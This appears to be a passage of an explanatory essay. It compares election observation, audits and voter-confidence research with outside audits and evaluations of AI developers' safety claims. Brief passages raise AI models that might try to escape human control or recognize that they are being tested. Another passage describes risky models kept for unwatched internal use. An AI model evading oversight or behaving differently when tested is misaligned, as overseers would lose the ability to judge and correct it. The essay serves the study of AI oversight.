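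Nobody can personally check a whole paper election either, as a defender of these systems could point out. Germany had 75,081 polling districts in 2009, and one person can watch the count in only one of them. But anyone could do what the observers in the other districts do, whereas most people could not check a cryptographic proof themselves. A proof alone therefore probably falls short of the German standard. A system that also kept a paper ballot, checked by the voter, could meet that standard because of the paper.

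Demirel and colleagues prefer random spot checks of the step in which officials shuffle the encrypted votes, because the public can grasp these more easily than a proof. To change the winner of a race decided by 40 votes, someone would have to alter at least 20 votes. If each altered vote has a one-in-two chance of being checked, the chance that the checks miss all 20 is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

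Gat proposes a system that voters can check without software. A transparent lottery machine draws a number in the voting booth, and the computer prints it on the receipt next to the voter's candidate. The other candidates each get the number of an earlier vote cast for them, so the receipt alone does not reveal the voter's choice. Officials publish every number with its candidate, in lists of about 5,000 that people can count by hand. Secrecy is weaker, however, because someone with both the receipt and the authority's private data could work out the vote.

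Experts disagree about whether mathematical proof would reassure voters. For *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues interviewed 33 American election specialists in 2024. One cybersecurity expert said, "You can't create voter confidence with math." Others thought voters would welcome direct evidence that they and outside specialists could test. In the four small American elections that have used these systems, voters mostly responded well, although some already trusted their local elections and saw no need for the extra security.

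### Publish the evidence or trust the experts?

The same disagreement has arisen over AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra says readers will generally have to trust that investigators are not lying, but should not also have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

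Cotra sees three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one, which is difficult if the investigators publish only their conclusion.

Cotra also thinks it is too early to focus on verifying developers' claims. Their claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions, so investigators should look for new evidence beyond the company's case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes public assessments that verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which would require developers to make claims precise enough to be proved false.

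*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and others, argues that publication alone is not enough. Many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. A full description of a company's defenses could help someone steal a model. Publication also lets the company decide what outsiders see, whereas an auditor with access can look for test results that the company softened or withheld. People already rely on financial audits without reading a company's accounts. The paper proposes standard reports that explain the auditors' reasoning, so that people can rely on AI audits in a similar way, even if the public sees only a redacted version.

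In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood, describes this proposal as "evidence-laundering", a term for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they do not state. Buck does not mean this as a criticism, since it can be a reasonable way to protect secrets. Reporting a fact that readers cannot check does not count as laundering, because they can still judge whether the conclusion follows from it, which is impossible if they are told only that private evidence looked reassuring.

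The two positions overlap in practice. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and says METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. They differ mainly on how much an investigator can leave out and still expect to be believed.

### What a lay person could check

With published evidence, a lay reader could catch some simple mistakes, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no." A reader could also read a sample of a model's replies to see whether it refused dangerous requests. But most people could not tell whether the requests were hard enough to be a fair test, or whether the model had recognized it was being tested.

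If experts vouched for a model's safety, lay readers could mostly check the auditor instead of the model. They could check who paid for the audit, which questions it covered and whether the company's announcement matches the auditor's conclusion. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and access, and for companies to let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff. The public would then at least know when the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

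Neither approach would meet the German standard, but that standard may be too strict for AI. The court based it on citizens' role in transferring state power. Anyone can also read a ballot, whereas even specialists have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

An important advantage of published evidence, as of end-to-end voting, is that doubters can choose who checks it for them. People who distrust AI companies could ask the companies' harshest critics to examine the evidence, and a critic who found a specific mistake could often show it to everyone else. If only approved auditors see the evidence, those critics have little to examine. The advantage is smaller than in voting, though, because experts may disagree about the same safety evidence, whereas sound programs that check the same electronic count should all agree. When experts disagree, people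 may believe the one who shares their view.

Commercial secrets are the hardest part of the dispute. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to keep useful information from competitors. A company could often publish how it monitors its models and keep its training methods private. But the evidence an outsider needs to judge how much AI is speeding up research may also show a competitor how to get the same speedup.

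## Whether observers and audits deter fraud and change doubters' minds

The German court expected public checks to affect both conduct and belief, and researchers have tested the two effects separately. In Ghana, observers reduced fraud at the places they watched, but parties moved some of it elsewhere. Positive reports from observers or auditors have usually raised voters' confidence only a little, and in Tunisia the main losing party's voters responded only to negative reports.

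### Voter registration in Ghana, 2008

Before its December 2008 election, Ghana registered new voters for 13 days. The electoral commission expected about 800,000 people and registered nearly 2 million. Some had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake. But the parties also drove supporters to the registration centers, where officials could not check anyone's identity. A party could later use the extra names to let people vote more than once.

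*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* describes an experiment that Ichino and Schündeln ran with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups. Observers tend to go where travel is easy or where they expect trouble, so comparing the places they visit with other places can mislead. The researchers therefore chose the places at random. They sent observers to 13 constituencies and none to 26 others with similar past voting. Within the 13, they picked about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units that make up a constituency. Observers arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit.

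Detecting displacement required the constituencies without observers. Suppose parties add 20 false names at each of ten centers, and observers then go to five of them. If the parties move all the false names to the other five, those centers have 40 each and the observed centers have none. The observers seem to have prevented 40 false names per center, but the total is still 200.

The number of registered voters in an electoral area grew by about 26 percent on average between 2004 and 2008. Growth was slower in constituencies with observers, and how much slower depended on where the observers were.

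| Electoral area in a constituency with observers | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Observed, one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Not observed, no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| Not observed, one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

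Observers seem to have discouraged false registration across a constituency, but unobserved areas close to an observer lost most of that benefit. Ichino and Schündeln conclude that party workers took some of their supporters to nearby registration centers instead. Stricter officials would not explain the extra registrations nearby, and officials in observed areas were only slightly more likely to say that registrants had to show identification (about 60 percent, compared with 56 percent elsewhere). A simpler analysis that ignored the distances between areas detected no effect of observers.

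The constituency-wide effect is the least certain of these results. If there were no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, which would be 87,000 if the same program covered the country. The presidential runoff was decided by fewer than 50,000 votes. But the constituencies were not a representative sample of Ghana, and both main parties were bringing in supporters, so the extra registrations would partly have canceled out.

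### Election day in Ghana, 2012

Four years later, another team worked with the same coalition on election day. According to Hanson's policy brief on the experiment, *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, the researchers decided where 1,000 of the coalition's 4,000 observers would go. They randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 percent of its polling stations, then picked the stations at random. The public learned which stations had observers only when the polls opened.

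The researchers looked for ballot boxes with more ballots than people had cast, and for stations reporting more votes than registered voters. They could collect these figures from unobserved stations too, without relying on an observer's opinion of what counted as fraud. Observed stations were about 60 percent less likely to show either sign. In constituencies with many observers, cases of more votes than registered voters rose by 13 percent at the unobserved stations, but the observers still reduced fraud overall.

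Fraud moved to unobserved stations much more in party strongholds, where local activists had the contacts to move it at short notice. In closely fought constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017) found that observers reduced violence at the stations they watched, but that activists in competitive areas moved it to unobserved stations, which takes less organization than moving fraud.

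### Models that outsiders do not watch

Scrutiny of AI could displace risk in a similar way. If outside tests before release became stricter, a developer could keep a risky model for internal use, where it might write code and help train later models with no outsider watching. The developer might not be trying to evade the tests, since a model too dangerous to sell may still be very useful to its engineers. Released models would then look safer each year, even if the risk inside the company were growing.

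Internal use also resembles a party stronghold, because the developer controls the computers, the staff and the logs. METR's study of four companies' internal agents examined some of this use, but only at companies that agreed to take part. An embedded evaluator could test whether its presence changed conduct by inspecting randomly chosen projects without notice and comparing them with the rest. It would also need records from teams that never expected a visit, for the same reason that the Ghanaian experiment needed constituencies without observers.

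### What observers' verdicts do to local trust

The Ghanaian experiments measured what parties did but not what voters believed. *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (Bush and Prather, 2017) studied what Tunisians believed in the week after their parliamentary election of October 2014. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 people face to face. About 200 heard only that the election had taken place. Another 400 heard that observers had praised the electoral law and the campaigns, and the remaining 400 heard that observers had criticized campaign funding and noted allegations of vote buying. A flier with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reinforced the message. Both messages drew on observers' actual reports, which were favorable overall.

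People then rated the election's credibility on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who heard the praise rated it 0.1 points higher than those who heard the criticism, and neither group differed significantly from people who heard nothing about observers. Among voters for Ennahda, the main losing party, criticism lowered the rating by 0.38 points. Praise had no significant effect on them or on any other group of voters. Supporters of the winning party, Nidaa Tounes, rated the election about half a point higher than everyone else, and criticism did not noticeably change their rating.

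Praise from observers could raise trust only so much, because 76 percent of the people who heard nothing about observers already had at least some trust in the results. Bush and Prather consider two explanations for the difference between parties. People may weigh new information against what they already believe, or they may accept only the findings that suit their side. The researchers did not measure people's prior beliefs in the survey, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

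Under the first explanation, a doubter can reasonably ignore good news. Suppose a voter thinks an election has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and believes that observers praise 90 percent of sound elections and 30 percent of unsound ones. Praise should raise the voter's estimate to 75 percent. If the voter instead believes that these observers praise 80 percent of unsound elections, the estimate should rise only to about 53 percent. Someone who distrusts AI companies could apply the same reasoning to METR, which has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence therefore helps even the company, because it gives doubters a reason to think METR would have disagreed if the risk had been high.

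The observer's identity matters for the same reason. Bush and Prather argue in *Who's There?* that observers add credibility only if local people think they are unbiased and capable of detecting fraud. In the October survey, it made no difference whether the observers were American or Tunisian. A second survey two months later found that Tunisians considered Arab League observers more credible than either. A reputation for credibility does not prove that an observer works carefully. Bush and Prather point out that a government may gain from inviting "zombie" monitors, because they will not issue the criticism that sways losing voters.

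Bush and Prather's later book, *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), covers more countries. It found that merely telling people that international monitors were present did not raise trust in any of the countries. Trust was modestly higher after favorable reports than after critical ones in Tunisia and the United States, but the book found no such effect in the country of Georgia.

### Telling voters about audits

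American officials often promote audits as a way to build confidence. A review of election auditing from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab found "no consistent evidence" that audits of the count had changed public confidence in either direction.

The 2020 presidential election offers discouraging evidence about whether audits change doubters' minds. Almost 95 percent of ballots were on paper that officials could audit, up from less than 80 percent in 2016, and states carried out more audits than ever before, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021). Yet when the center surveyed 1,600 voters a year after the election, Republicans still lacked confidence in the system. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) later brought the scattered audit results together. Republicans' distrust might have been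 worse without the audits, and many people may never have heard what the auditors found.

In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans to test the effect of telling people about an audit. One group read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups read the same as the second, plus that the audit had found a difference in the vote count, which was 0.02 percent for one group and 1 percent for the other.

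Learning that an audit had taken place made no measurable difference. Learning the size of the discrepancy slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but did not significantly raise confidence that the election was accurate and secure, or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

A discrepancy of 1 percent reassured people about as much as one of 0.02 percent. Jaffe and colleagues consider this rational, because the audit confirmed the winner in both cases. But in a race as close as Georgia's in 2020, a 1 percent discrepancy would call for an investigation. Respondents may have taken a precise number as a sign of careful work without considering whether it was a good result.

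In a second experiment, people compared the audits of two imaginary counties and chose the county whose result they trusted more. Whether officials published the audit results mattered most. People preferred audits with publicly posted results, and were least confident when officials had kept the results to themselves. They also preferred audits of 10 percent of the ballots to audits of 1 percent. The number of miscounted ballots the auditors found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect.

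Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of these points but disagreed about who should conduct audits. Republicans and independents strongly preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the partisan reviews in Wisconsin and in Maricopa County, Arizona. An auditor's independence may therefore reassure one side and alarm the other, depending on whom people picture as the outside auditor. Supporters of each party also had more confidence in elections their party had won.

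These choices show which audits people prefer, but not whether any audit would persuade someone who already believes an election was stolen. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment that used real audit data instead of imaginary counties. People saw a graphic about one jurisdiction's audit or, for comparison, a graphic about recycling. The paper reports that every version of the audit graphic raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, but that the effect seemed specific to the place audited. This is sensible, since an audit of one county provides little evidence about another. An audit of one AI model should likewise do little to raise trust in a competitor's.

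### Answering false claims before people hear them

An audit usually comes after losing candidates have begun to allege fraud. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of countering such claims in the United States and Brazil. One was a correction from a credible source speaking against its own interest, such as a politician vouching for an election their party lost. The other, prebunking, warned people that they might hear false claims about a coming election and explained how officials protect the vote.

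Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil* reports that prebunking and corrections both raised confidence in elections in the two countries. Prebunking worked better than corrections in Brazil, and its effects were strongest among people who were most inclined to believe claims of fraud or most misinformed. This is some of the best evidence that information can reach doubters as well as people who already trust the count. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, a member of the team, said prebunking works because it gives people "novel facts about how elections are secured." If he is right, explaining how the checks work may be more useful than just assuring people that they exist.

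The messages may not change broader beliefs as easily. According to a report on the team's research grant, published by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2024), one treatment had no measurable effect on overall confidence in elections or on beliefs about how common fraud had been in 2020 and 2022. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about Republicans, the group that has doubted American elections most since 2020.

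### Winners, losers and AI

Some of the distrust has more to do with losing than with the quality of the evidence. In Jaffe and colleagues' survey, conducted while Biden was president, most Democrats thought officials miscounted fewer than 1 percent of ballots. Only 13 percent of Republicans agreed, and most Republicans put the figure above 5 percent.

Voters' confidence in elections shifted after Trump won in 2024. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* suggests that this probably reflected a change among influential officials, who stepped back from election denial after years of casting doubt on the 2020 election. But the side that had complained most about 2020 had also just won, so the effect of the officials' new message is hard to separate from the effect of winning. Neither explanation depends on better audits. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab's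 research overview, *Voter confidence*, finds no clear causal link between confidence and some prominent election practices, such as voter ID laws. It adds that the wording of a poll question largely determines whether confidence looks high or low.

AI has no direct equivalent of losing an election, but people have a stake in whether others accept a safety claim. Investors and customers gain if a developer can release its model, while people who want development to slow down, or who expect AI to take their work, lose out. If they all reacted like Tunisian voters, a critical audit would mostly affect people who were already worried, and a favorable one would persuade hardly anyone. Customers might be harder to reach, because they would have a reason to dismiss a warning about a product they depend on.

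Voters who lose an election may win the next one and regain their confidence, but people who oppose a company's plans have no scheduled second chance. They may also have objections that an audit cannot address. Stewart (2022) distinguishes confidence in the conduct of elections from trust in the whole electoral process and from the legitimacy of the government. Similarly, someone could accept that a model lacks a dangerous ability and still think that a private company should not decide whether to build its successor.

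### When a claim deserves less trust

Many of these experiments measure success by whether confidence rises, which makes sense if researchers have good evidence that officials counted the votes correctly. But an AI developer's safety claim may be wrong or poorly supported, and a good audit should then make people trust it less. By that measure, Kenya's observers might have looked effective in 2017 if their praise had raised confidence in a result that the Supreme Court soon found unverifiable.

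Prebunking carries the same risk. Election officials can warn people about types of fraud claims that courts and auditors have already examined. But an AI company that told the public to expect false accusations about its next model would be encouraging people to dismiss criticism that no one had examined yet, some of which might be right. Corrections from unexpected sources are safer in this respect. A longtime critic who confirms a company's claim has little reason to flatter the company, though even a critic can be wrong.

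A better measure of success is whether people can tell strong claims from weak ones. Carey and colleagues' prebunking messages helped people distinguish true from false statements about election procedures, according to Tech Policy Press. Suppose people start with 50 percent confidence in every safety claim. An audit program that raises confidence to 60 percent for strong and weak claims alike makes the public more trusting but no better at judging claims. One that raises it to 65 percent for strong claims and lowers it to 35 percent for weak ones helps people judge claims, even though average trust may not change.

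None of the experiments described here covered AI developers, so researchers cannot use the results to predict how much an outside audit would raise trust in one. They could adapt the designs by showing people either a well-supported safety claim or a weak one, and varying who chose the auditor and how much of the evidence the company published. They would need to recruit enough people who already distrust AI companies and ask for their views before and after the experiment. The most useful result would be how much more those people trusted the well-supported claim than the weak one.
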